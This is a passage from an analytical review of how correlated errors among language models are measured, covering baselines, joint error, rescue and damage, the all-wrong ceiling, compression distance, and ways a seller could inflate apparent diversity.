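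The effect can be large. In an invented example, ten near-copies share a pattern of 70 right and 30 wrong answers on 100 questions, except that each model's result flips at random on 5% of questions. On average, each model fails on 32% of questions and any two fail together on 27%, compared with 10% if their failures were independent. Their error consistency is 0.78.

Now suppose the analyst predicts each model's result on a question from the share of the population that fails it. If the population is the ten near-copies, their residuals sum to zero on every question and the average correlation is −0.11, which looks like slight diversity. If the analyst adds 90 unrelated models with the same accuracy, the correlation between two near-copies becomes about 0.75. The ten models have not changed, and any two of them still fail together on 27% of questions.

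A critic could use the same trick to exaggerate dependence. The simplest baseline makes almost any two models look dependent, and adding models that answer at random can raise the measured correlation among the others, as it did for the random forests. Neither side has to change a model's outputs, so tests for added noise or changed prompts would not reveal the manipulation. But anyone with the full table of right and wrong answers can fit a different null model to it and add other models that answered the same questions.

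### Shared difficulty may be the danger

The obvious reply to Jo and colleagues is that a shared failure harms users whatever its cause, so adjusting for difficulty removes the failures they are worried about.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) provide an extreme case in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open models to estimate quantities in 529 questions and formed teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, each answering separately. Relative to the model's average error on the same question in the same run, the copies' errors were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model), so with a baseline this detailed, copies of one model count as independent. Yet averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Mixing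 five different models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% relative to those models' single-model teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

What is called "difficulty" can also be a shared misconception. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions, using several companies' models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

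The failures were concentrated in two of the program's 15 conditions. Both involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Under item response theory, the affected inputs would count as hard. But 27 of the 48 versions made no errors, so the task was possible, and the failing versions shared a mistake in geometry. Voting still reduced the average number of failures across all possible groups of three from 387 to 131 per million inputs, because most groups contained at least two versions without the mistake.

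These cases are a strong argument against using a difficulty-adjusted score to decide whether a pair of models is safe. Such a score is more useful for predicting how the pair will do on other questions. In the earlier example, the two models fail together on 7.2% of an even mix of easy and hard questions. On hard questions alone the figure would be 14.4%, and on easy ones 0.04%. A tester who had estimated the difficulties could foresee this difference, which can't be worked out from the overall rate alone. The adjustment also helps trace shared origins, as it did in Ali's study. The tester still needs to know the joint error rate on the questions the pair will face.

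### Choosing a baseline in practice

Jo and colleagues recommend a procedure for comparing baselines rather than any single baseline. Evaluators should first justify the population, using what they know about who built the models and how, and check that the questions cover the skills the benchmark is meant to test. They should then list the null models they consider reasonable and decide, on theoretical grounds, which sources of agreement each one may treat as expected. This is compatible with the reply above, because someone who cares about joint failure can choose not to treat agreement caused by question difficulty as expected. A conclusion is defensible if all the reasonable null models lead to it. If their results differ, the evaluator should look for the structure behind the discrepancy.

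A modest way to allow for difficulty is to sort the questions in advance. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models on 224 coding problems. Their baseline assumes that all tests are equally hard, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so they analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately. This captures difficulty only crudely, but the categories depend on what a test covers and not on which programs failed it, so the sorting cannot hide a weakness shared by all the programs. Programs by different models still failed the same tests far more often than the baseline predicted, and majority votes of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected under independence.

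Because their null models had disagreed on the two leaderboards, Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and looked for structure, giving each evaluated model two abilities instead of one. On HELM, the models still fell along a single line that closely tracked overall accuracy, so one ability per model and a difficulty for each question describe the results well. The researchers leave open whether the models are independent, because if similar training produced all of them, the population would lack the contrast needed to expose a shared weakness.

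The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. Differences between subjects, such as mathematics and reading, did not explain the clusters, which matched the models' contributors and families more closely. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models show some excess agreement. They reject a null model with two abilities as inappropriate here, although it could have accounted for the clusters, because the second "ability" would largely reflect where a model came from.

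## The view that only joint failure and rescued errors count

Someone who adds a second model as a check wants to know how many of the first model's errors it will correct and how many will get past both. The two-by-two table gives these numbers directly, without any assumption about how unrelated models would behave. If model 1 is already in use, rescue is c/N, the share of questions that model 2 gets right and model 1 gets wrong. Damage is b/N, the share that model 1 gets right and model 2 gets wrong. The joint error rate, d/N, is the share that both get wrong.

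The counts also make one kind of manufactured diversity easy to spot. In the table at the start, making model 2 fail on 20 more questions doubled the disagreement rate. But rescue stayed at 10% and joint error at 20%, while damage rose from 10% to 30%. A buyer who saw all three numbers would see that model 2 had only become worse.

### Which measures predict a gain from voting

Kim's audit of 30 models tested whether common measures of diversity predict the benefit of combining models. Kim defined the benefit as the accuracy of a majority vote minus that of the group's most accurate member, and calculated it for all 31,900 groups of two, three or four on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. The audit covered five measures, averaging the first four over pairs in larger groups:

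- the disagreement rate;
- the joint error rate;
- "strict diversity", the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong;
- error overlap, which is the joint error rate divided by strict diversity;
- focal diversity, which looks at the questions one member fails and is higher when fewer of the others fail on them too.

In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right, so combining their answers could have helped. But voting beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups of three.

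Strict diversity, disagreement and joint error mostly reflected accuracy. The best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy together explained 84–99% of the variation in how these measures ranked groups of three on MMLU-Pro and a second benchmark, TruthfulQA. For error overlap and focal diversity, they explained 23–56%.

The next table gives each measure's rank correlation with the gain from voting in groups of three, before and after Kim controlled for accuracy.

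| Measure | Before control | After control |
|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | −0.667 | +0.292 |
| Error overlap | +0.537 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | −0.537 | +0.049 |
| Joint error | −0.449 | −0.432 |

Only joint error kept its sign, and it also stayed negative on TruthfulQA and under every other accuracy control Kim tried. When Kim repeated the analysis on random subsets of the models, 95% of the results fell between −0.539 and −0.193. The positive figure for strict diversity was much less stable, shrinking to +0.092 under a more flexible control.

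This is modest support for joint error. The correlation was close to zero among nine models of Chinese origin, and it weakened on hard questions. Joint error was also a poor predictor of which groups of three would gain on new questions. In Kim's test, it ranked a group that gained above a group that did not in only 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The identity given earlier also implies that joint error and disagreement carry the same information at a fixed average accuracy. The practical advantage of joint error is that it points in the right direction even without controlling for accuracy.

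### Rescue and damage

The gain from a vote is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of right answers it loses. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) measures the two separately for pairs of models. Ten open-weight models answered each question 24 times. Ali then pooled the answers of two models at a time, giving the more accurate one 60% of the voting weight. The test set had 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA and 198 from GPQA Diamond, both graduate-level multiple-choice benchmarks, and 98 from digital-forensics challenges that the models investigated with software tools.

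The starting point is an exact relationship:

damage = rescue + accuracy gap.

If a partner is 5 points less accurate than the main model and rescues 10% of questions, it must be wrong on 15% that the main model gets right. A weaker partner always puts more right answers at risk than it can correct errors. To gain, the vote therefore generally has to accept a larger share of the partner's corrections than of its mistakes, in this example more than 1.5 times as large. Ali writes the gain as

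gain = α × rescue − γ × damage + remainder,

where α is the share of rescue questions that the pooled vote gets right and γ is the share of damage questions that it gets wrong. The remainder comes from questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. Pooling can repair a shared failure if the right answer came second among each model's 24 answers, behind a different wrong answer each time. This was rare, and the remainder averaged no more than 0.2 percentage points in size.

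On SuperGPQA, α averaged 0.34 and γ 0.17. At those rates, the partner in the example would add about 0.9 points. A partner that rescued as many questions but was 15 points less accurate would subtract about 0.8 points.

Ali also adjusts the correlation of errors for accuracy, dividing it by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. If p is the accuracy of the main model and q that of its partner, then

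rescue = q × (1 − p) × (1 − adjusted correlation).

An independent partner would rescue q × (1 − p) of the questions. An adjusted correlation of 0.4 means the real partner rescues 60% as many, and a value of 1 means it rescues none.

Ali tested how well several quantities predicted the gain across 45 pairs of models. The table gives the share of variation in the gain that each one explained (R²). The "combined formula" uses rescue, the accuracy gap, and the values of α and γ from SuperGPQA.

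| Predictor | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined formula | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Rescue | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted correlation | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Raw correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The raw correlation was almost useless everywhere. It tends to be low when two models differ widely in accuracy, and those are often the pairs in which the weaker model does the most damage. The adjusted version was far better on SuperGPQA but no better on the forensic questions, where accuracy gaps were wide, damage mattered more than rescue, and only 7 of the 45 pairs gained. The combined formula performed best overall, though on GPQA Diamond its numerical predictions were slightly worse than assuming no gain.

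Algebraically, the adjusted correlation equals error consistency divided by its maximum, so adding errors can lower it too. In the numerical table, making model 2 worse left rescue at 10%, while the rescue expected of an independent partner fell from 21% to 15%. Rescue itself is therefore the better measure for anyone worried about gaming.

### The ceiling set by the all-wrong rate

A system that always picked the better of two models' answers would gain exactly the rescue share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies the same reasoning to larger groups. A router sends each question to one model, a cascade tries a cheap model first and passes on the questions it seems unsure of, and a vote selects the most common answer. If each of these systems must return an answer that some member gave, it fails whenever every member is wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot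 exceed

1 − all-wrong rate,

and the most it can add to the best single model is that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best of 67 models was right on 83.6% of questions, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2%. No selection method could have scored above 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points.

Chen turns this into a test that a developer can run before building a router, vote or cascade. The developer grades every model on a sample of questions, counts the ones that all of them failed, and calculates a lower confidence limit for the all-wrong rate. If even the largest gain that limit allows wouldn't justify the cost, none of these systems is worth building. For MATH-500 the limit is 3.0%, so the gain could be at most 13.4 points if the best model's accuracy is taken as given.

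Even when the all-wrong rate is low, however, combining models may gain little over using the best one. With a pool of 15 models on a mix of easier benchmarks, a perfect selector would have gained 4.4 points. Chen tried four routers, and the best captured 9% of that gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. One router was a language model that read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the best model and so gained nothing. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, shows a similar gap for voting. Only one of its 359 multiple-choice questions was missed by every model, so a perfect selector would score 99.7%. A vote of the three most accurate models scored 90.0%, the same as the best model alone, and votes of five or seven scored 91.1%.

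The ceiling also does not apply when another model reads the candidates and writes its own answer, because that answer can be right even when every candidate is wrong.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the all-wrong rate

For two models, the all-wrong rate is the joint error rate, which can be calculated from the correlation and the two accuracies. With three or more models, accuracies and pairwise correlations are not enough. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong on half of all questions. Any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The first and last rows below are Chen's two cases, and the middle row is full independence. The last column assumes that a majority vote is right when at least two models are.

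| None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Highest accuracy from picking an answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

A buyer who knew only the accuracies and correlations could not tell these groups apart, even though a perfect router would score 100% with one group and 75% with another.

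The last column, which is not in Chen's paper, adds a complication. The group that never fails all at once has the worst majority vote, because its errors always come in twos. In general, for three models,

majority-vote error = 3 × average joint error rate − 2 × all-wrong rate.

At a fixed joint error rate, a higher all-wrong rate makes the vote more accurate, because more of the shared errors fall on questions the vote would already get wrong, and fewer lead wrong models to outvote a correct one on other questions.

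This helps explain an apparent conflict between the two authors. When Kim replaced joint error with the all-wrong rate, the correlation with the gain from voting weakened from −0.432 to −0.101. Kim responds, correctly, that the audit and the ceiling concern different quantities. The formula suggests using mainly joint error to plan a majority vote, and the all-wrong rate to work out how much a perfect router could achieve.

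### The all-wrong rate across 67 models

The three-model example is artificial, so Chen checked whether pairwise figures mislead in practice. Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard way of building a joint distribution from pairwise data. It gives each model a hidden, normally distributed score on every question, and the model fails when its score falls below a cutoff. Chen set the cutoffs to match the models' error rates and the correlations between scores to match how often pairs failed together, then calculated how often all 67 models should fail at once.

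On MATH-500, the predicted rate was 2.1% using one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% using a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate was 5.2% (17 of 330 questions, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

Chen attributes the excess to questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose 3% of questions are like this and models fail independently on the rest. The all-wrong rate never drops below 3% however many models a developer adds, but the copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero. The data fit this explanation, since the ratio of observed to predicted rates was 1.0 for pairs and rose steadily with group size.

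In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen gave the hidden scores the ordinary correlation between marks of right and wrong, which is lower than the correlation the scores need. The observed all-wrong rate was 32 times the 0.16% that version predicted, but most of that gap came from using the wrong correlation.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, uses the same kind of copula to estimate how much an ensemble can reduce its errors. Chen concludes that such estimates are too optimistic. The disagreement may matter little for small groups. Turkmen and colleagues found that their method of choosing models was most competitive for groups of about three to seven, while the discrepancy Chen found is largest for the full pool of 67.

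Chen found similar excesses on a harder set of mathematics problems, where all 67 models failed 13 of 298, and on programming problems, where all 18 models in a smaller pool failed 5 of 63. By contrast, each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models with complete results. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five AI judges graded. All 18 failed 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, an all-wrong rate of 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). The rate was 24.1% when an answer needed every judge's approval and 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough.

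Guessing probably explains much of the contrast. If ten models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. A large pool can therefore have a tiny all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test even when no model knows the answer, so the ceiling is weak evidence of what a real system could achieve. The free-response test also had fewer models, which may explain part of the contrast, since 18 models are more likely than 52 to all miss a question.

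### Choosing models by what they rescue

If only rescued errors count, a developer should be able to build a better group by choosing models for the new questions they answer correctly. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) tested this in *CopRoute* on ten datasets with pools of 11 to 500 models. Their method puts the most accurate model first, then repeatedly adds the model that correctly answers the most questions missed by all those before it. For each new question, it calls models in that order and stops at a point chosen so that at least one is right 90% or 95% of the time, so a better order needs fewer calls.

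Ordering the models by pairwise joint error instead took an average of 1.59 more calls. Ordering them by error correlation took 6.25 more, not much better than a random order at 7.78. A random order that favoured accurate models did better than correlation, at 4.28. The differences were smaller in pools of 100 models, where joint error took 0.13 extra calls and correlation took 0.98.

The test somewhat favours the rescue method, because the method directly targets the outcome that the test measures. A right answer also helps only if the system recognises it. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Kasa and colleagues took the final answer from whichever called model their router rated most likely to be right. With the 90% target, this scored 80.97%. Calling all 11 models scored 80.19%, and using the best model every time scored 81.39%. The extra models rescued many questions, but the router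 did not pick their right answers often enough to beat the best model alone.

Measuring the final result still requires choosing a baseline, which this view seemed to avoid. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), Kim gave a model two candidate answers from different models and let it write its own. On questions that require combining facts from several news articles, accuracy was 9.3 points higher than when the model saw one candidate twice. But it was only 1.0 point higher than when the model saw one candidate once, and 3.0 points lower than when it saw none. The intervals for these last two comparisons included zero. A seller could quote the 9.3 points as the value of diversity, although much of that gap came from the harm of repeating an answer. In another experiment, with stronger candidates and different questions, repetition helped. Kim recommends stating the comparison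 whenever someone credits a gain to additional models.

### Accuracy, rare events and the need for correct answers

Joint error tends to fall as accuracy rises, so on its own it cannot show whether two models are independent. Two identical copies of a 90% accurate model fail together on 10% of questions, while two independent 60% accurate models fail together on 16%. The copies are safer because they fail together less often, even though the second copy adds nothing. Kim, Ali and Chen each address this by accounting for accuracy. Kim compares groups after controlling for it, and Ali compares rescue with what an independent partner of the same accuracy would achieve. Chen subtracts the all-wrong rate from the best model's error rate, which gives 0 percentage points for the copies and 24 for the independent pair.

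Chen also tested diversity among models of similar accuracy. Six models scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. When each group voted with three answers, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points, and it was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Less correlated errors seem to help when models are about equally accurate, though the benefit is small.

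The all-wrong rate is also hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. Chen's main result rests on 17 questions, about ten more than the copula predicted, so a few wrong answer keys could explain much of the excess. For the programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only those whose accepted solution passed the grader. Chen also reports exact intervals and acknowledges that the counts are small. Measuring an all-wrong rate of 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 graded questions. Kasa and colleagues had the same problem with a correction meant to predict joint failures from questions that every model called so far had missed. There were so few of these questions that the correction made no difference in 12 of 20 comparisons and sometimes increased the number of calls, so they left it out of their standard method.

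All these counts require knowing the correct answers. Even the ceiling test, which Chen describes as free because it needs no trained router, requires somebody to grade the questions. Ali accepts this requirement and tries to reduce the amount of grading. With one graded answer per model and question, the combined formula ranked pairs of models reasonably well (a rank correlation of 0.73 with their true gains). With two answers each, pooling the votes and measuring the gain directly worked better, at 0.90. Grades from one set of questions may not carry over to another. When Kasa and colleagues ordered models using one dataset and applied the order to a set of long reasoning puzzles, it took 24 to 43 extra calls per question. A company that doesn't know the answers to its own questions can't count rescues or joint failures on them, so it needs evidence it can collect without grading, such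 as the text the models write.

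## The view that patterns in models' writing predict shared failures

Tieman and Markou propose a measure that needs no answer key. They collect ordinary prose from two models, estimate how much structure the texts share, and use the result to predict how often the models will give the same wrong answers elsewhere. They treat a model as a process that turns prompts into text, and call the differences between these processes "generative-process diversity".

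Tieman and Markou argue that comparing the meaning of the texts would not be enough, because two models can express the same idea through different processes, or different ideas through similar ones. Comparing the models' test answers covers only the questions on the test. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the workings of most commercial models, so Tieman and Markou infer similarity from the text alone and don't claim to recover what a model computes.

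### Compression distance

A file compressor such as gzip shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. If two texts share regularities, compressing them together takes less space than compressing each one separately. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turned this into a measure called normalised compression distance:

distance = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of the two texts joined together. If y has the larger compressed size, the formula gives the extra space y needs when compressed after x, as a fraction of the space y needs alone. A distance near 0 means that y adds almost nothing new, and a distance near 1 means that compressing y after x saves almost no space.

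*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates this with very short strings. The strings "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. The string "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 bytes when joined to "ababa", so the distance between those two is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.80.

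Tieman and Markou use a compressor called PPMd, which predicts each byte (usually one character) from those just before it, so shared habits of phrasing can improve compression as well as exact repeats. On a sample of 16 models, three other compressors ranked the pairs of models in much the same order as PPMd (correlations of 0.88 to 0.96), but Tieman and Markou did not check whether distances from those compressors also predict failures.

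### The permutation control

Compression distance also depends on which characters a text contains, whatever their order. To remove this component, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response at random, 20 times over. A shuffled response has the same length and the same number of each letter as the original, but no words or phrases. They then measured the distances between shuffled responses and, for each prompt, fitted a straight line across all pairs of models:

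real distance = intercept + slope × shuffled distance + residual.

The final measure is the residual averaged over prompts. It is positive if two models' texts are further apart than the shuffled versions predict, and negative if they are closer. For example, Granite and Hermes had a raw distance of 0.675, and GPT-5.6 and Grok had 0.678. The two pairs' residuals were −0.047 and +0.013, so the texts differed in how they were organised despite the similar raw distances.

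The adjustment reverses the main result. With the models' accuracies held fixed, pairs with a larger raw distance shared slightly more failures (a correlation of +0.101), and so did pairs with a larger shuffled distance (+0.150). Only pairs with a larger residual shared fewer (−0.148). A buyer who used a compressor to pick models with dissimilar outputs, without making the adjustment, would therefore tend slightly to choose models that fail together. Tieman and Markou conclude that the order of the text carries the useful information. That may be right, but the finding needs repeating on other models because its sign depends on one adjustment.

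### Predicting failures on other tasks

The texts came from 38 models, which answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times under the same sampling settings. The prompts come from Infinity-Chat, a collection that Jiang and colleagues created for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar models' open-ended responses are. Tieman and Markou measured failures separately, on ten benchmarks that include mathematics, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. Each model answered every question five times.

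For each question, they paired each of one model's five answers with each of the other's, giving 25 pairings. They dropped the pairings in which both answers were right and calculated the share of the rest in which both models gave the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct option is A. Model 1 chooses B three times and A twice, while model 2 chooses B twice, C once and A twice. Both are right in 4 pairings, and both choose B in 6 of the other 21, or 29%.

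Some wrong answers tempt almost every model, so Tieman and Markou compare this rate with a baseline taken from the other 36 models. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is how often two wrong answers from the other models match, then

expected rate = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The final score corrects for the expected rate as error consistency does. With invented figures, if each model is wrong 30% of the time and h is one half, the expected rate is about 9%. An observed rate of 20% would give a score of 0.11/0.91, or about 0.12.

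This baseline adjusts for tempting wrong answers but not for uneven difficulty, because the fraction uses each model's overall error rate. Two models that fail together only because some questions are hard can still score above zero. But a misconception common to all 38 models raises h, so the score only partly reflects it.

Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the score also combines how often two models fail together with how often they then choose the same wrong answer. A greater distance might therefore predict only that the models make different mistakes on the same questions. Different mistakes would help someone who compares the models' answers, but they would not make more of those answers correct.

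### How strong the association is

The table shows the average correlation between each kind of distance and the shared-failure score across the ten benchmarks, with 95% intervals. A negative correlation means models further apart share fewer failures. "Semantic distance" measures how much responses differ in meaning, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers.

| Measure | Accuracy controlled | Accuracy and the other measure controlled |
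|---|---|---|
| Compression residual | −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) |
| Semantic distance | −0.019 (−0.108 to +0.070) | +0.160 (+0.074 to +0.246) |

The −0.216 is the main result, and the corresponding figure was negative on every benchmark. The contrast with semantic distance also appears without these controls. When Tieman and Markou sorted pairs by the compression residual, the average shared-failure score fell from 0.167 in the closest band to 0.086 in the most distant, compared with a drop from 0.141 to 0.139 when they sorted by semantic distance.

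The positive figure for semantic distance does not mean that varied meaning is harmful, because the two measures have a correlation of 0.789, and controlling for one removes most of the variation in the other. Semantic distance may also be an imprecise measure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from the same collection and examined pairs of responses that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the measured similarity came from the responses answering the same prompt.

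Even the overall correlation of −0.216 is modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared failure, after the controls. Only four of the ten individual benchmarks had an interval that excluded zero. The strongest correlations were on two very hard tests, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA Diamond (−0.340). The overall interval is based on the spread of the ten benchmark results, but all ten use the same 38 models and the same distances. The interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty about other models, and the ten negative correlations are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from ten separate studies.

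The correlation also depends on how accuracy is controlled for. Before any control for semantic distance, it was −0.026 with a straight-line adjustment, −0.110 with a curved one and −0.143 with one based on ranks. Tieman and Markou defend the rank-based version as the best fit to their data.

The study is also observational. Two models might write alike and fail alike because they learned from similar data. Similar writing would still predict shared failures in that case, as long as nobody manipulated the writing. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing distant models would improve an ensemble.

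### What separating the tasks protects against

Measuring distance on open-ended prose and failure on multiple-choice questions rules out a common form of circularity. If both measurements came from the same benchmark, a model that made extra mistakes there could look both more different from other models and less dependent on them. With separate tasks, extra mistakes on the multiple-choice questions do not change the distance. A developer also could not increase the distance by training a model to answer a known benchmark differently, unless the training changed how the model writes.

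But the separation protects a buyer less than it protects the study. A buyer who uses the distance because no answer key is available sees only the prose, which a seller can change directly. Tieman and Markou compared models as they found them and did not try to manipulate the measure. They say it can reflect prompting and decoding (the method of choosing each next word) as well as the model itself, and they consider this appropriate because companies deploy a model together with its instructions and tools. However, one model under two different prompts could then count as two different processes.

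Other research suggests that much of what distinguishes models' writing is superficial, such as word choice and formatting. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When they replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as bold text, headings and bullet points, it was still right 73.1% of the time. With punctuation and formatting removed and the words in random order, accuracy was 88.9%, but shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. Tieman and Markou's control removes the effect of letter frequencies but not of word choice, which identifies a model much better.

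One base model can also acquire two very different styles. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on responses written by Llama and another on responses written by Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the copies made the same mistakes. In programming, at least, style can change while correctness stays the same. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) stripped comments, type labels and local variable names from AI-written code, and it still solved the same number of problems.

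### How a formatting wrapper might raise the distance

These results suggest a way to game the measure, although nobody appears to have tested it. A seller could offer one model under two names, with a small program that adds headings, a stock opening and a closing summary to each of the second version's finished responses. The program would leave the final answers on a benchmark unchanged, so both versions would make the same errors, apart from chance variation between runs.

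Suppose that, before the rewriting, a typical response from each version compresses to 400 bytes and the two together compress to 700. Their distance is 300/400, or 0.75. If the rewriting adds text to the second version's response that takes 100 bytes, and the first version's response doesn't help compress it, the second response grows to 500 bytes and the pair to 800. The distance rises to 400/500, or 0.80. Collecting more responses would not remove the increase, because the measure compresses each pair separately and so can't use the added text in one pair to shorten it in another.

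Translation is a real case of an added layer affecting compression distance. When Cilibrasi and Vitanyi applied the method to Russian literature, it grouped the original texts by author, but the English translations partly by translator. They warn that the method sorts texts by features that users have not chosen and may not recognise. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) calls this kind of classification a "black box".

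But the permutation control might cancel the wrapper's effect. The fitted line in Tieman and Markou's data had an average slope of 3.13, so if the wrapper raised the shuffled distance by 0.01, the line would predict an increase of about 0.03 in the real distance, and the residual would rise by only 0.02. If the shuffled distance rose by 0.02, the residual would fall slightly. A wrapper that swapped stock phrases for others with similar letters would probably do better against this control than one that added rows of symbols.

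The type of change also mattered in an older experiment. In *Evaluating the Impact of Information Distortion on Normalized Compression Distance* (2007), Granados, Cebrián and colleagues used compression to group 14 classic books by author. Replacing words with random characters made the groups less accurate, but replacing the most common words with asterisks did little harm and sometimes helped.

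A direct test would compare four systems: a model, an identical copy, a copy wrapped in the formatting program, and an unrelated model of similar accuracy. The tester would measure the original model's distance from each of the others on open-ended prompts, then run all four on the benchmarks. Repeated runs of the identical copy would show how much distance arises by chance. If the wrapped copy looked about as distant as the unrelated model but still gave the original's wrong answers, the wrapper would have manufactured diversity. If the wrapped copy stayed as close as the identical copy, the control would have worked against that wrapper, though perhaps not against a better one.

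The tester would need to fit the line for each prompt on a fixed set of ordinary models before adding the altered copies, because each residual depends on the other models in the comparison. A seller who could choose those models could shift the score without rewriting any text. Repeating the test with a prompt that requests the new format would also be worthwhile, because a prompt can change the model's answers as well as its style, while a program that runs afterwards cannot.

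## Does injected randomness create independence?

The crudest way to make two copies of a model look different is to have one answer at random some of the time. This lowers every similarity metric computed from answers, but it leaves most of the original model's errors uncorrected because a random guess is usually wrong.

### A noisy copy

In an invented example, model A answers four-option questions and gets 80% right. Model B is A plus a small program that replaces 20% of A's answers with an option drawn at random. A quarter of those draws match A's original answer, so B gives A's answer 85% of the time and each of the other options 5% of the time. Out of 100 questions, both models are right on 68, only A is right on 12, only B is right on 1, and both are wrong on 19.

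The table gives the expected results for this and other amounts of noise.

| Share of A's answers replaced | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's accuracy | 80% | 69% | 52.5% | 25% |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 13% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Error consistency | 1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Correlation of errors | 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0 |
| CAPA, chosen answers only | 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 100% | 89% | 71% | 33% |
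| Joint error rate | 20% | 19% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Rescue | 0% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Damage | 0% | 12% | 30% | 60% |

With 20% noise, error consistency falls by a third, but B still fails on 95% of the questions A fails. For every error of A's that B corrects, B gets twelve questions wrong that A answered correctly. Even a selector that always picked the right answer when either model gave it would score only 81%.

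The score of 0.66 is also lower than the share of results B copies directly from A, which is 80%, because the accuracy gap multiplies that share by 0.83 in Klein and colleagues' formula. Dividing by the highest score the two accuracies allow, about 0.72, raises error consistency to 0.93. This adjustment undoes most of the effect in this case because nearly all of B's new errors fall on questions A gets right.

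In the last column, B guesses on every question, so it is independent of A and the score of 0 is correct. Enough noise does create independence, but only by removing whatever made B worth consulting.

The program does not affect compression distance. It improves the other similarity scores, but the seller loses 11 points of accuracy. Another trick improves the CAPA score with a smaller loss of accuracy.

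### Lowering CAPA without changing an answer

CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so a seller can lower the CAPA score by changing only those probabilities. Suppose two identical models put 0.97 on their chosen option and 0.01 on each of the other three, and are right on 80% of questions. If the seller flattens the probabilities of one or both models to 0.7 for the chosen option and 0.1 for each of the others, the models still choose the same options.

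| Probabilities | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model flattened | 0.941 | 0.622 | 0.84 |
| One model flattened | 0.682 | 0.482 | 0.39 |
| Both models flattened | 0.520 | 0.395 | 0.21 |

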